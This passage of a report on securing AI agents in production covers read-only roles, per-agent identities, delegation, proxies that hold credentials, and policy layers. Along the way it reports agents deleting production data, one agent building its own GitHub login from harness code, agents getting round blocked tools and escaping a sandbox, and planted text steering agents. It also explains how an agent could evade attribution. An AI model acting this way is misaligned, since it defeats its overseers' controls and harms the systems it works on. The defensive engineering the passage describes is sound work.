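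The last problem is working out the cause of an incident afterwards. The live system's log shows that an engineer restarted the payment worker at 14:35, but the advice to restart it is in a chat history on another company's servers. Nobody can easily match the two, or tell whether the engineer edited the command before running it. At Meta, the agent had posted its advice on an internal forum, where colleagues could find it. If the advice had come through a private chat, the company's systems might have shown only that an employee made a bad change.

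When an agent has direct access, its harness can record the user's request, the model's proposal, the approval and the result in one place. Few teams seem to do this, since only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited agent actions.

### Does friction make people think?

The best argument for working by hand is that it makes someone read the error. An engineer who copies a log line into a chat has to find the line first, and may recognise the fault or remember a similar one. Running the command by hand also puts the result on the engineer's screen before anything else happens. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) contrasted earlier copy-and-paste work with using coding agents that iterate by themselves, where "you do not think".

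Their main experiment supports part of this. They gave 36 programmers an agent that sometimes wrote code that passed the provided tests but contained a hidden fault. Participants failed to fix the fault in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the fault, compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they found it, perhaps reading or thinking. Slowing people down could therefore help, but the tasks may also have taken longer because participants who found a fault then had to fix it.

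But attention fades with repetition, and copying is very repetitive. An engineer can select 20 lines and paste them without reading them, just as a developer can click "approve" without reading. Even the caution that follows a failure wears off quickly. Immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, the programmers caught the hidden fault in 12 of 24 tasks. When one trouble-free task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall difference between tasks before and after a visible failure, but the drop matches the decline that Anthropic measured over a session.

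Reading more of an agent's steps does not reliably help people catch its errors. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed long lists of steps missed errors and felt overwhelmed. A redesigned display made participants more confident, especially when they were wrong.

None of these experiments compared people who ran commands by hand with people who approved the same commands by clicking, so the size of any benefit from copying is unknown. The reply is probably stronger for lookups, where most of the repetition is and where a mistake changes nothing. In the payment example, the engineer copied 20 identical log lines and learned little from them. The restart was a better place to pause because it was the only step that changed the live system, and the engineer checked the command but not the reasoning behind it. Asking what evidence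 showed that the worker had hung, rather than that the order was faulty, might have sent both of them back to the earlier part of the log.

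## How far does read-only access go?

Read-only access lets an agent investigate a live system without a person relaying each query. It also prevents deletions like those at Replit and PocketOS, if software outside the model enforces the restriction. It does not keep the data private or stop a person from acting on a wrong diagnosis.

### Telling an agent not to write, and preventing it

The weakest form of read-only access is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "do not change anything in production". The agent's credential still permits changes, so if the model issues a command to delete a table, the command will work. Lemkin's code freeze at Replit was such an instruction. Rittenhouse of AWS and Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warn that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system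 prompt is not a security control*. The instruction is still worth including because it saves the agent from trying commands that will fail, but it doesn't reduce the damage the agent could do.

A database can enforce read-only access itself. It runs each query as a specific database user and checks that user's rights first. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can give the agent's user just three rights: CONNECT (open a connection), USAGE (refer to the tables in a named group) and SELECT (read their rows). If the agent then sends `DELETE FROM orders`, the database returns an error, whether the command came from the agent's own mistake or from text planted by an attacker.

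Some tools instead inspect each query and reject those that look like writes. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) discloses a flaw in one such filter, in an MCP server that AWS publishes for PostgreSQL. The filter's list of forbidden inputs was incomplete, so an outsider could modify supposedly read-only data by planting a crafted query in content that reached the server while an authorised user was working. AWS corrected the list but calls a minimal database role the strongest control. Such a role grants only the rights the agent needs, so nobody has to anticipate every way of writing data.

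Many organisations also point the agent at a replica, a copy of the database that continually receives changes from the main one (the primary). According to PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby*, a replica rejects every command that would insert, change or delete rows, and does not allow even temporary tables. However, some database functions can still write to other databases or act outside the database. And if the primary fails and the replica takes over, the replica starts accepting writes, even from sessions that were already open. An agent logged in to a replica as an administrator could therefore gain write access during an outage without anyone granting it. A user with only the SELECT right would still be unable to change the tables, so it makes sense to use both controls.

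Cloud providers' ready-made read-only roles can be broader than they sound. AWS's *ReadOnlyAccess* policy includes `cassandra:Select`, which reads rows from a database, and `appconfig:GetConfiguration`, which reads an application's settings. AWS's *How do I resolve "Access Denied" errors with the ReadOnlyAccess policy* recommends a narrower policy, ViewOnlyAccess, for listing and describing resources without reading the data in them. Only AWS can edit these policies, and ReadOnlyAccess had reached version 185 by May 2026. A team that assigns it to an agent therefore also gives the agent any permissions AWS adds later.

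In Kubernetes, the "get" permission can allow more than reading. On the `nodes/proxy` resource, it lets the holder run commands in every pod on a machine, and those commands bypass the audit log. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that this "is not a read-only permission". A team that tried to build a read-only role by granting "get" on every resource would therefore also let its agent run commands in pods.

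Developers can also leave the write functions out of the agent's tools. Kostyukov lists several MCP servers that support this, relying on the projects' own descriptions rather than an audit of the software. One for Kubernetes has a setting that blocks creating, updating and deleting. One for Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs, has no such setting, but an operator can start it without its write tools. Removing a tool achieves little if the agent has a shell with an engineer's login, because it can run the same command there. Microsoft found that its own agent could reach an action blocked in one tool through a different channel.

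A row limit caps how much data one query returns, but it does little to protect the database from heavy work. For example, a query that counts every order may read millions of rows to return a single count. A timeout limits the work by stopping any query after a few seconds. Row limits can also hide evidence, as shortened pastes do. A tool that returns at most 100 rows would show an agent fewer than a third of the 310 waiting payments.

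### Envoy's data harness

Envoy makes software that signs in visitors and controls access to buildings, so it stores records of who went where and when. Mun (2026), in *When writing the code is the easy part*, describes how the company gave a model read access to its production systems:

1. An engineer files a ticket asking for access, and another person approves it.
2. The engineer receives access for a short period.
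3. The model sends its queries through an internal MCP server, which has no functions for writing or deleting.
4. The server runs the queries on a replica, under a read-only user.
5. The server replaces identifying data with stand-ins and passes the result to the model.

If any safety step cannot run, the request fails and the model gets nothing. Envoy's engineers mapped every column of the company's relational databases in advance, and the server replaces a column's contents even if nothing marks them as sensitive. Ordinary, predictable software makes the replacements, so they do not depend on the model's judgement.

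Mun reports that checking whether a feature works in production now takes about ten seconds instead of half an hour, and that finding out why something broke usually takes a minute or two instead of an hour. Envoy measured these gains itself, and Mun does not say how many cases there were or how often the answers were wrong.

The company also found an unexpected use for the model, which can now check the real data for cases that a planned change would mishandle, including undocumented ones. Engineers had postponed some changes for as long as a year because nobody knew what they would break. Envoy can also run its questions on a schedule, though Mun does not explain who requests and approves access when no engineer is asking.

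### How stand-ins work, and where they fail

Stand-ins work much like the labels AIOpsShield puts in place of outsiders' text, but they are meant to hide whose record the model is reading. In this invented example from the online shop, the software replaces only email addresses.

| Record | In the live system | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Failed payment, 14:02 | ana.lind@example.com | Person-7F3 |
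| Failed payment, 14:11 | sam.osei@example.com | Person-C08 |
| Support ticket, 14:20 | ana.lind@example.com, "page frozen" | Person-7F3, "page frozen" |

If a customer's address is always replaced with the same code, the model can work out that the customer whose payment failed at 14:02 is the one who complained at 14:20, without learning who that is. One way to make these codes is to combine each address with a secret key and compute a short code from the result. If no key were used, anyone with a list of likely addresses could compute the code for each one and look for a match.

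Free text is harder to protect. The ticket might include the sentence "This is Ana Lind, please call me on 555-0142." Replacing the address in the email column leaves her name and phone number visible. Replacing all the text would also hide the complaint, and software that searches for names will miss some nicknames and misspellings.

Error messages have the same problem, as Pydantic's *The logs I never read* illustrates. Pydantic sells a monitoring service and, for data protection reasons, cannot log its customers' raw requests. But when one customer's requests kept failing, the error message included the value that had caused the failure, a 19-digit number. The number was harmless, but a different faulty request could have put a name or a password in the same place. An agent searching the logs took the number for an identifier. An engineer noticed that it looked like a time, which led them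 to the right field. If software had replaced the number with a placeholder, the engineer could not have noticed this in the agent's results.

Rare combinations of facts can also identify someone. Suppose an employer has 2,000 staff. One in 20 works on the laboratory floor, one in 50 arrives before six in the morning, and one in ten joined this month. If these facts are independent, the expected number of people who fit all three is 2,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 0.2. If a door record shows that Person-7F3 fits all three, probably nobody else does, and a colleague could guess who it is.

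If a customer's pseudonym is always Person-7F3, facts about them build up over months of conversations, which makes them easier to identify. Using a new pseudonym for each investigation would prevent that, but the agent could not then recognise a customer who had the same problem last month.

### Overnight triage on the Kiro team

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the AWS team that runs the servers behind Kiro uses an agent to investigate alarms. A program monitors the ticket queue and starts a separate session for each ticket. The agent can read logs and connects to AWS accounts under read-only roles. Its prompt includes an index of 107 written guides, each for one kind of incident, and it opens the full guide when a ticket matches. For ambiguous judgements, the system queries models from three providers and gathers more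 evidence if they disagree.

At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm indicated that a model's responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, linking each claim to the query behind it. The diagnosis narrowed the cause to a bug or a capacity problem but did not establish which. The on-call engineer read it and decided what to do.

A week earlier, another alarm had looked like a capacity shortage affecting a whole model. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the team's isolated groups of servers. Further read-only checks exposed a bug in a system the service depends on. Somarouthu says an engineer could have done this work, but not on a weekend night across dozens of accounts.

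Reads made up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls. At that rate, an incident with 300 calls would include about nine that weren't reads, few enough for an engineer to review carefully. But the proportion of reads doesn't measure the risk, because one call was enough to delete PocketOS's volume, and even a read can return a password.

The other calls also show that the system can write, even if it cannot change the AWS accounts. The agent posts on tickets, corrects documentation that misled it and drafts new guides for engineers to review. The system stores engineers' corrections and adds them to every later session. Somarouthu admits that the software that captures these corrections once accepted whatever text was pending. An error or a planted instruction stored this way could mislead the agent long after the original ticket closed.

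As with Envoy, the Kiro team measured its own results, and Amazon sells Kiro. We can't tell from two successful investigations how often the agent is wrong.

### What can go wrong when an agent only reads

Read-only access can expose a credential that allows writing. Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys in objects called Secrets. Its built-in "view" role excludes them because, as Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains, reading them would let someone act as other accounts. Withholding only the "get" permission doesn't protect Secrets, because permission to list them also reveals their contents. Credentials stored elsewhere are harder to exclude. Microsoft points out that an ordinary cloud command can return a key, and that logs and configuration files can contain passwords as plain text. Microsoft's agent memorised a customer's secret after a legitimate read. If a read-only agent finds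 an administrator's password and has any tool that can use it, it can do as much damage as the administrator could.

Data can also leave through another tool, as when Microsoft's agent sent a test image to an outside website. An agent that can read orders and post to a public issue tracker can publish a customer's address, and its database role does not prevent this.

Heavy queries can slow a live system, even when they run on a replica. PostgreSQL clears old versions of rows from the primary, but a long query on the replica may still need them. The replica then either delays its updates, leaving its other users with older data, or cancels the query. An administrator can avoid these cancellations with a setting that makes the primary keep old row versions for longer, but those versions then take up space in the database that customers use.

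Replicas also lag behind the primary, often slightly but sometimes by much more. In the payment example, an agent might report that an order was still waiting when the worker had just charged the card. An engineer who resubmitted the payment could charge the customer twice.

The agent's wrong conclusions may be the most serious remaining risk, because the person who receives them usually has write access. In an August 2026 complaint that Kostyukov quotes, Claude Code stated as fact, without checking, that something had corrupted a database record. It then suggested deleting the record, but the user stopped it.

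A report that finds no problems can also mislead, because anyone who trusts it has no reason to look further. Langfuse, which makes monitoring tools for language-model applications, has agents search four production environments for a weekly review. Max (2026), in *How we use agents to review production infrastructure*, says the agents missed many errors until engineers specified which data to query and how to filter it.

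Sometimes the diagnosis goes straight to another agent. On its developer blog, AWS describes a setup in which one agent investigates an incident and writes a repair plan. Software then passes the plan to Kiro, a second agent that runs unattended and can write files and use a shell. Text planted in a log could mislead the first agent and so affect what Kiro does, even though the first agent has no permission to change anything.

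### What still needs write access

A read-only agent cannot make repairs. In the payment example, it could find the empty currency field and draft the fix, but it could not set order 48213 aside or restart the worker afterwards. It also could not restore an old version of the checkout page, add servers during a surge or replace a leaked password.

An agent can go further if it can write to something other than production. LaunchDarkly, whose software lets companies switch features on and off, reports in *Stories from the Factory Floor* that it uses three agents to take an alert as far as a proposed code change without routine human involvement. The agents need write access to the code repository, but the live system stays the same until a person or an automated process accepts the proposal and releases it.

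Some diagnoses need write access. Engineers often confirm a cause by changing one thing and watching the result, such as resubmitting the failed payment with the currency filled in or making a program log more detail for ten minutes. An agent that cannot do this can only compare events it didn't cause, which makes it easier to mistake correlation for cause, as Palcuie saw Claude do. An agent limited to a PostgreSQL replica cannot even add an index to see whether it speeds up a slow query. A team can run these tests in staging, but a fault that depends on live traffic or one customer's data may not appear there.

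## Whose authority does an agent act under, and where are its credentials kept?

An agent that repairs a live system needs a credential with write access. Many agents use one that isn't their own, either the login of the engineer who started them or a service account (an account for a program, not a person) that a whole team shares. The agent then usually has more permission than its task needs, and nobody can tell from the logs who was responsible for its actions. An organisation can fix much of this by giving each agent its own identity and limiting its permissions to those of the person it works for. It also has to keep the credentials where the agent can use them but not read them.

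### Borrowed logins and shared accounts

An agent on an engineer's laptop usually starts with all the engineer's permissions. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) named this condition after the processor mode reserved for an operating system's core. They searched agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI for equivalents of 116 operating-system mechanisms drawn from standard textbooks. Only 11 mechanisms had an equally dependable equivalent, and 65 had none. Most of the missing mechanisms were protections, such as separate privilege levels and tamper-proof logs.

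In experiments on three agents, an agent could still write a file through the shell after its file tool had blocked the write, because the check covered only the file tool. Sub-agents, the helpers an agent starts to share its work, inherited their parent's permissions, so a helper that only has to search a log may be able to delete it.

A shared service account needs the permissions of everyone who uses the agent. If support staff use the agent to look up orders, engineers to restart servers and administrators to delete old databases, the account needs all three permissions, and anyone who can talk to the agent may be able to use them all. Teleport, which sells access-control software, says companies must either make the shared role too broad or leave people whose work requires the most access unable to do it.

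Under either arrangement, the live system's log also lacks information an investigator needs. If the agent uses an engineer's login, the log records its commands under the engineer's name, even those the engineer never saw. If it uses a shared account, the log identifies the agent but not the person who made the request. In one of Teleport's examples, the only information available to AWS is that "agent-bot requested GetOrder", so an investigator would know that the agent looked up an order, but not who wanted it.

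The agent's own records can't reliably show who asked for an action. Li, Huang and colleagues point out that an agent writes its own log. All three agents they tested also accepted a forged entry in a saved conversation as a genuine message from the user. An organisation that wants to know who asked for a deletion needs a record the agent cannot edit.

### How a junior employee gets an administrator's action

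A shared agent can let people do things they don't have permission to do themselves. This is called the confused deputy problem. Outsiders can exploit it by planting text for the agent to read, but it can also happen without an attacker.

Norm Hardy named this problem the "confused deputy" in 1988. He described a compiler that had permission to write in a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held the company's billing records. When a user told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, it overwrote the records. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

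A shared agent can fail in the same way. Suppose the online shop's operations agent runs under an account that can change anything in the payment system, because administrators also use the agent. A trainee in customer support is only allowed to look up orders.

1. The trainee asks the agent to clear a payment that has been stuck for an hour.
2. The agent decides to empty the queue, and the harness sends the command under the agent's account.
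3. The payment system checks whether that account may empty queues, and it may.
4. The shop loses all 310 waiting payments.

The payment system would have refused the command if the trainee had typed it. Hardy's user named the file, but the trainee only described a goal, and the agent chose the forbidden action as the way to reach it. A request from someone with no technical knowledge can therefore cause an agent to run an administrator's command.

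If the agent has a shared memory, the trainee could also affect other people's sessions, a risk Microsoft warns about. For example, the trainee might tell the agent that emptying the queue is the usual fix for slow payments, and the agent might save that advice. A week later, an administrator asks the agent to deal with slow payments, and it empties the queue. Checking the administrator's rights would not prevent this, because the administrator is allowed to empty the queue. Shared skills (packaged instructions that an agent loads), connectors and settings create the same risk.

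### An identity for each agent

A company can begin by giving every agent its own identity. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* explains how this works in AgentCore, the AWS service for running agents. An agent keeps the same identity whether it uses an AWS role, an API key or an OAuth token (which lets a program use someone's account on another service without their password). A security team can then trace one agent's actions across all these systems, and can shut out that agent without locking out an engineer or every other agent.

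At the start of December 2026, AWS previewed identities for individual agents and other programs in IAM, its system for managing permissions. These identities use SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running software. A SPIFFE identity is a name that resembles a web address, such as `spiffe://shop.example/agents/payment-triage`. The program uses a short-lived signed document to prove that the name belongs to it.

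According to 林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, a Taiwanese news report, AWS issues the credential in three steps:

1. An administrator defines an identity template, which describes the program that may have the identity.
2. When the agent runs, AWS's Security Token Service compares its actual environment with the template. The comparison might cover the cluster it runs in, for example.
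3. If they match, the service issues a short-lived credential.

The agent needs no stored password to obtain its first credential, so there is no password in a configuration file for another program to find.

The credential comes in two forms. A JWT, a signed piece of text, lasts at most an hour. An X.509 certificate, the kind websites use to prove their identity, lasts 12 hours by default, and an administrator can shorten this to as little as one hour. An expiry time would probably have helped PocketOS, where the agent found an old token that still worked, because a one-hour token would have expired long before then.

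Expiry does little against an agent that misuses a credential it has just received. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a credential that expired after an hour would have lasted long enough. Other limits on the credential therefore matter. A related feature, which AWS (2026) extended to its European Sovereign Cloud in August, lets programs exchange their AWS credentials for short-lived tokens that outside services accept. Administrators can control how long a token lasts and which service it is for, known as its audience. A payment provider that checks the audience would then reject a token intended for a monitoring service.

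An identity establishes only which agent is making a request. The agent's permissions come from elsewhere, usually a role. Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation* describes one existing method, in which a program presents its SPIFFE certificate to the IAM Roles Anywhere service and receives credentials for an AWS role. If that role allows everything, the credentials do too. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) similarly argues that the new AWS identities help only if the permissions behind them are narrow.

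KBY Technologies also cites press reports that each sub-agent will get its own identity and credentials. A company could then let a sub-agent search logs without giving it all its parent agent's permissions. In the agents that Li, Huang and colleagues tested, sub-agents inherit all the parent's permissions.

The preview has built-in support for agents that run in AgentCore or AWS's Kubernetes service, but not for agents that run on an engineer's laptop. A company also can't assign an identity to an agent it doesn't know about.

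### Acting on behalf of a named person

A separate identity shows which agent acted but not who asked it to. To show both, the credential has to name the person as well as the agent, which security engineers call delegation. In impersonation, the agent uses the person's own login and can't be told apart from the person.

In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a format for delegation called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. Its tokens can name both the person whose rights apply and the program using those rights. IETF participants have since proposed extensions for AI agents. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on how to apply existing identity standards to agents.

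Cloud providers have begun to pass this information between their own services. AWS's *Trusted identity propagation overview* describes a request that carries the person's identity, the service they want to use and the scope of access, such as read-only. The receiving service uses these details and the person's permissions to decide whether to allow the request. Since June, AWS (2026) has also let customers' own applications look up the accounts assigned to a signed-in user and get temporary credentials for them. An agent built into such an application could therefore use the user's access instead of a shared account.

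Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, tackled a harder case, an agent on an engineer's laptop. The agent and the engineer run the same programs on the same machine, so AWS normally can't tell them apart. Steele's demonstration separates them in four steps:

1. When a command needs AWS credentials, a login program on the laptop looks for signs of an agent. Many agents label the programs they start. Claude Code, for example, sets a variable called `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`.
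2. The login program sends what it found to the company's identity server. A feature of macOS 27 called App Attest proves that the message came from an unaltered copy of the login program.
3. The identity server issues a signed token that names the engineer, the agent and the agent's session.
4. AWS copies these details into CloudTrail, its audit log.

The record Steele published identifies the person as `aidan` and the coding agent as `amp`, and includes the session number and the laptop's serial number. If a storage folder disappears, an engineer can trace the deletion to the conversation that caused it. The company can also write a rule that lets an engineer read certain files but blocks an agent working for that engineer from reading them.

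The detection in step 1 is unreliable if an agent tries to evade it. App Attest proves that the login program is genuine, but the program can report only what it detects. An agent could start a command without the telltale variables and detach it from its own process, and Steele's program would then attribute the command to the engineer. Under a rule that gives engineers more access than agents, the agent would gain that extra access. Steele presents the demonstration as a way to improve operations, not to lock agents out, and admits to not having closely reviewed its AI-written code. Steele suggests adding a fingerprint check before the program issues credentials for sensitive roles, which would make the engineer prove their presence.

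### The intersection rule

Once a request names both the person and the agent, the system can combine their permissions. KBY Technologies quotes AWS's principle that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". A stricter rule allows an action only if the person's permissions, the agent's own permissions and the current context all allow it. The agent's effective permission is then *P* ∩ *A* ∩ *C*, where *P* is the set of actions the person may take, *A* is the set the agent may take and *C* is the set that fits the current context.

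Suppose an on-call engineer at the online shop asks the agent to deal with the stuck payment queue. The shop's system opens a session that covers only the payment system.

| Action | May the engineer do it? | May the agent do it? | Does it fit this incident? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the payment worker's log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Restart the payment worker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
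| Restart the checkout website | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Refund a customer | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Empty the payment queue | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |

Each request was refused for a different reason. The website is outside the incident. The engineer isn't allowed to make refunds, although the agent is, because the finance team also uses it. The agent could have refunded a customer if it had used a shared service account with its four permissions. The engineer may empty the queue by hand, but nobody has given the agent permission to do it. The agent could still have emptied the queue if it had used the engineer's own login.

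If the support trainee makes the same request, the first column changes. The trainee isn't allowed to do any of the five things, so the agent can't do them for the trainee either. This restriction doesn't depend on the trainee knowing about it or the agent remembering it.

Cloud systems already apply a simple form of this rule. AWS describes a software company whose customers share one support agent. When a request comes from a customer's own AWS account, both the software company's policy on the agent and the customer's policy on the caller must allow it. These policies control who may use the agent, but not what it may do afterwards.

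Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent applies the rule to the agent's actions. It has four user roles. Readers can watch the agent but not direct it. Users can chat with it but can't change how it behaves for others. Operators can manage its shared settings, but only administrators can approve or delegate high-privilege actions. Before the model starts reasoning, the platform uses the caller's role to decide which tools to load, which systems the session can reach, which memories the agent can see or change, and which credentials it may use. Microsoft's rule is that the environment may narrow the caller's authority but the agent must never widen it.

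This also guards against the trainee's bad advice. As a user in Microsoft's system, the trainee could ask questions but not write to the memory that an administrator's session reads. An operator could still save bad advice there by mistake.

The context is the hardest of the three sets to define. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with apps on an Android phone. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's purpose changes with every request. An agent asked to comment on one bug report needs only to open that report and write in its comment box. No one could list the exact permissions needed to "find out why payments are stuck", because the steps depend on what the agent finds. A team can still set rougher limits in advance, such as one service, read-only access and an expiry time of one hour.

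*P* has no obvious value when nobody has made a request, such as when an alarm starts the Kiro team's agent at 2:33 in the morning. The team could use the on-call engineer's permissions, but they are broad and the engineer may be asleep. It would be safer to define a small, fixed set of permissions for unattended sessions and switch to the engineer's only when the engineer joins.

An action can satisfy the intersection rule and still be unwise. In the payment example, the restart passes all three tests in the table, but it was the wrong repair.

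### A machine for the agent, with the controls outside

The rule fails if the agent can find a more powerful credential or alter the software that enforces the limits. Microsoft's first design was vulnerable to both because the harness, the code the model wrote, its tools and its credentials were all on the same machine. Microsoft had copied this arrangement from coding assistants, which usually have a person watching. The agent could read the harness's source code and used what it learned to build its own GitHub login.

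Adding more checks to that machine would not have fixed the problem. Microsoft explains that a program on the machine can inspect the agent's commands, but the agent can also inspect the program, then change, stop or bypass it. A rule in a prompt fails all three of the long-standing criteria that Li, Huang and colleagues use to judge such controls: nothing should be able to bypass the control, nothing should be able to tamper with it, and people should be able to verify that it works.

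Microsoft therefore divided the system:

| Part | What it does | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted runtime | Runs the harness, which applies policy and sets up tools and logins | No |
| MicroVM | Runs the code the model writes, and tools such as git | Yes |
| Outbound proxy | Checks requests that need a login and adds the real credentials | No |

A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly. Each agent has its own, where it can freely install packages, open files and start programs. Microsoft chose microVMs over containers, a lighter form of isolation, because containers on one machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in that kernel could let code in one container reach the others. A microVM has its own kernel, and the processor helps keep it separate from the rest of the machine.

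Stronger models make this boundary more important. In the incident Faisal described, OpenAI agents escaped a sandbox meant to keep them offline, then attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Isolation now has to contain agents that try to escape, as well as agents that run faulty code.

By default, Microsoft blocks all outbound traffic from the microVM except to a list of approved destinations, which the agent can't change. If the agent tries to send a screenshot to a text-recognition website, the request is blocked.

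A list of approved destinations does not stop malicious code from leaking a credential through a site the agent has to use. An agent that repairs code, for example, needs to reach GitHub, where anyone can publish text. If the microVM held a real GitHub token, malicious code from a downloaded package could read the token and post it on GitHub without breaking the network rule. Microsoft's solution is to keep the token out of the microVM.

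### One git push through the proxy

Inside the microVM, a tool that needs to log in receives a handle, a meaningless string that stands for a credential. Only the proxy can exchange the handle for the real credential. Programs such as git and the Azure and Kubernetes command-line tools request credentials in the usual way, so Microsoft did not have to rewrite them.

Suppose the online shop uses this design and its agent has fixed the checkout page that left the currency field empty. The agent now has to use `git push` to upload the fix to a shared repository on GitHub.

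1. The model asks to push the branch `fix-currency` to the repository `shop/checkout`, and the tool call runs in the microVM.
2. Git asks for a login and receives a handle.
3. Git sends its request towards GitHub with the handle in place of a token.
4. The proxy stops the request at the edge of the microVM and checks the handle. It must belong to the tool call now running, and nobody may have used it before. The request must also go to `shop/checkout` and do nothing except push that branch.
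5. If all the checks pass, the proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived GitHub credential and sends the request on.
6. GitHub accepts the code, and the handle stops working.

The real credential is kept only outside the microVM, so it never appears in the agent's files, the tool's output, the logs or the text the model reads. Anthropic moved access tokens out of its own sandbox for the same reason.

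The checks in step 4 also limit what a hostile program in the microVM could do with a handle:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Send the handle to an attacker | The attacker gets a string that works only through the proxy |
| Use the handle again after the push | The proxy refuses, because each handle works once |
| Push to another repository, or post the code publicly on GitHub | The proxy refuses, because the destination does not match |
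| Change who can access `shop/checkout` | The proxy refuses, because the handle covers only the push |

A proxy is a good place for these checks because a push has to go through it whether the agent uses git, a script or some other program. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a research system that uses the same idea for agents that use web browsers. It applies its rules to the web requests that mouse clicks produce, because those requests show what the agent is trying to do. Rules about the clicks themselves would be of little use, since a click can do almost anything.

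The design also concentrates risk in the proxy. Every login depends on it, so a fault could stop all the agents from working, and someone who took control of it could collect many real credentials. Still, the proxy runs a fixed program that engineers can review and test, so it is easier to defend than a machine where a model continually writes and runs new code.

### What the proxy does not solve

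The proxy protects the credentials an agent logs in with, but not secrets in data the agent is allowed to read, such as the payment provider's password in the worker's configuration file. The filter Microsoft is testing for such secrets can remove only what it recognises, so it may miss an unusual password that looks like an ordinary word.

Permitted requests can also carry private data out. An agent that is allowed to push to `shop/checkout` could include a file of customers' addresses in its change. The handle, the destination and the operation would all be correct, so the proxy would let the push through. If the repository were public, anyone could read the addresses. To catch this, the shop would also have to inspect the contents of the change.

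Microsoft found that an MCP server could add functions after a team had connected it, and that the protocol had no way to detect this. A server that the team approved for reading tickets might later be able to delete them. Microsoft has fixed this in its own system, but other organisations would need to keep a list of approved functions and block any others.

The proxy also can't detect when a permitted action is a mistake. Microsoft's agent could still have made its unsafe shutdown with a valid handle, because it had permission to shut down machines.

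## Who decides whether an agent's change may go ahead?

A valid credential shows that an identity may shut down machines, but not that shutting down this machine now is a good idea. An organisation can leave that decision to permission rules, a reviewed playbook, software that scores each action's risk, or a person. Rules and playbooks work well for situations somebody foresaw. They are much weaker against a mistake that looks reasonable, so it also matters how easily the organisation can reverse a change.

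### Why the command does not settle the risk

In the invented case of the stuck payment queue, an agent might consider restarting the worker, scaling the service (starting more workers) or purging the queue (deleting everything in it). Any of these can be right or wrong, although a purge sounds the most dangerous and a restart the least.

| Action | Useful or harmless when | Harmful when |
|---|---|---|
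| Restart the worker | It has hung on a fault that a restart clears | It is halfway through charging a card, and the new worker charges the card again |
| Scale the service | Payments arrive faster than the workers can process them | The database is already overloaded, and more workers slow it further |
| Purge the queue | The queue holds only test payments | The queue holds 310 real ones |

The text of a command may not identify its target. `kubectl scale deploy/payment-worker --replicas=3` sets the number of payment workers to three but doesn't name a group of machines. Kubernetes' command-line tool sends the command to whichever group the terminal is set to use, so the same line can change staging in one window and the live shop in another.

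The evidence for a change also matters. In the payment example, one worker had hung on order 48213, and nothing suggested a shortage of workers. Extra workers might have cleared the payments behind that order, but they would have hung too if the queue had handed it out again.

Microsoft reached the same conclusion with its Azure SRE Agent. It now judges an action by the operation, the target and the evidence. When the agent wrongly shut down a virtual machine, it had permission to do so but had evidence from only three of the five safety checks.

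### Five layers of permission in Microsoft's network

A separate Microsoft system, described by Malik and colleagues, controls what agents may do to network equipment in hundreds of data centres. Whenever an agent calls a tool, an authorisation engine checks who the agent is and whom it works for. It then applies five layers of rules, any of which can block the call. The right-hand column of the table applies the same idea to the online shop.

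| Layer | Microsoft's example | A possible rule for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The caller must belong to a security group | The caller must be in the on-call group |
| Tool | The agent may use the service that maps the network, but not the one that controls devices | The agent may use the queue tool, but not the refund tool |
| Function | It may look up a device, but not update its configuration | It may read the queue's length, but not purge it |
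| Parameter | It may not name an environment that begins with "prod" | It may name only the payment queue |
| Execution context | It may act only during an active incident, on at most ten devices | It may act only while the alert is open, on one worker |

The lower layers are necessary because even a read-only function can be too broad. An agent allowed to "query devices" without further limits could list every device in the network.

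The paper's sample policy covers the service that maps the network. A reader role may look up devices and query the map. A writer role may also update configurations, except in environments whose names start with "prod-" (the pattern `prod-.*`), such as "prod-east".

The pattern relies on consistent names, so it would not catch an environment called "production-east". A list of permitted names is safer because it blocks any unexpected name. Another role in the paper works this way, allowing only data centres whose names begin with one of three prefixes.

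The team that runs a tool writes its policy and keeps it in a version-controlled file, where reviewers must approve any change. For the first three months, a central team managed all the policies. After the tool teams took over, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month, though some of that improvement may have come from growing experience with the system. Approved changes, including mistaken ones, take effect within 30 seconds, and Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the tool teams may lack the security expertise to write correct policies.

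### Playbooks that write for the agent

The agents may write to monitoring services and to corporate and development tools, if the tool's policy permits it. They may read core platform services and network devices, but the engine blocks all writes to them. To change a device, an agent has to start a playbook, which has its own limited write permission.

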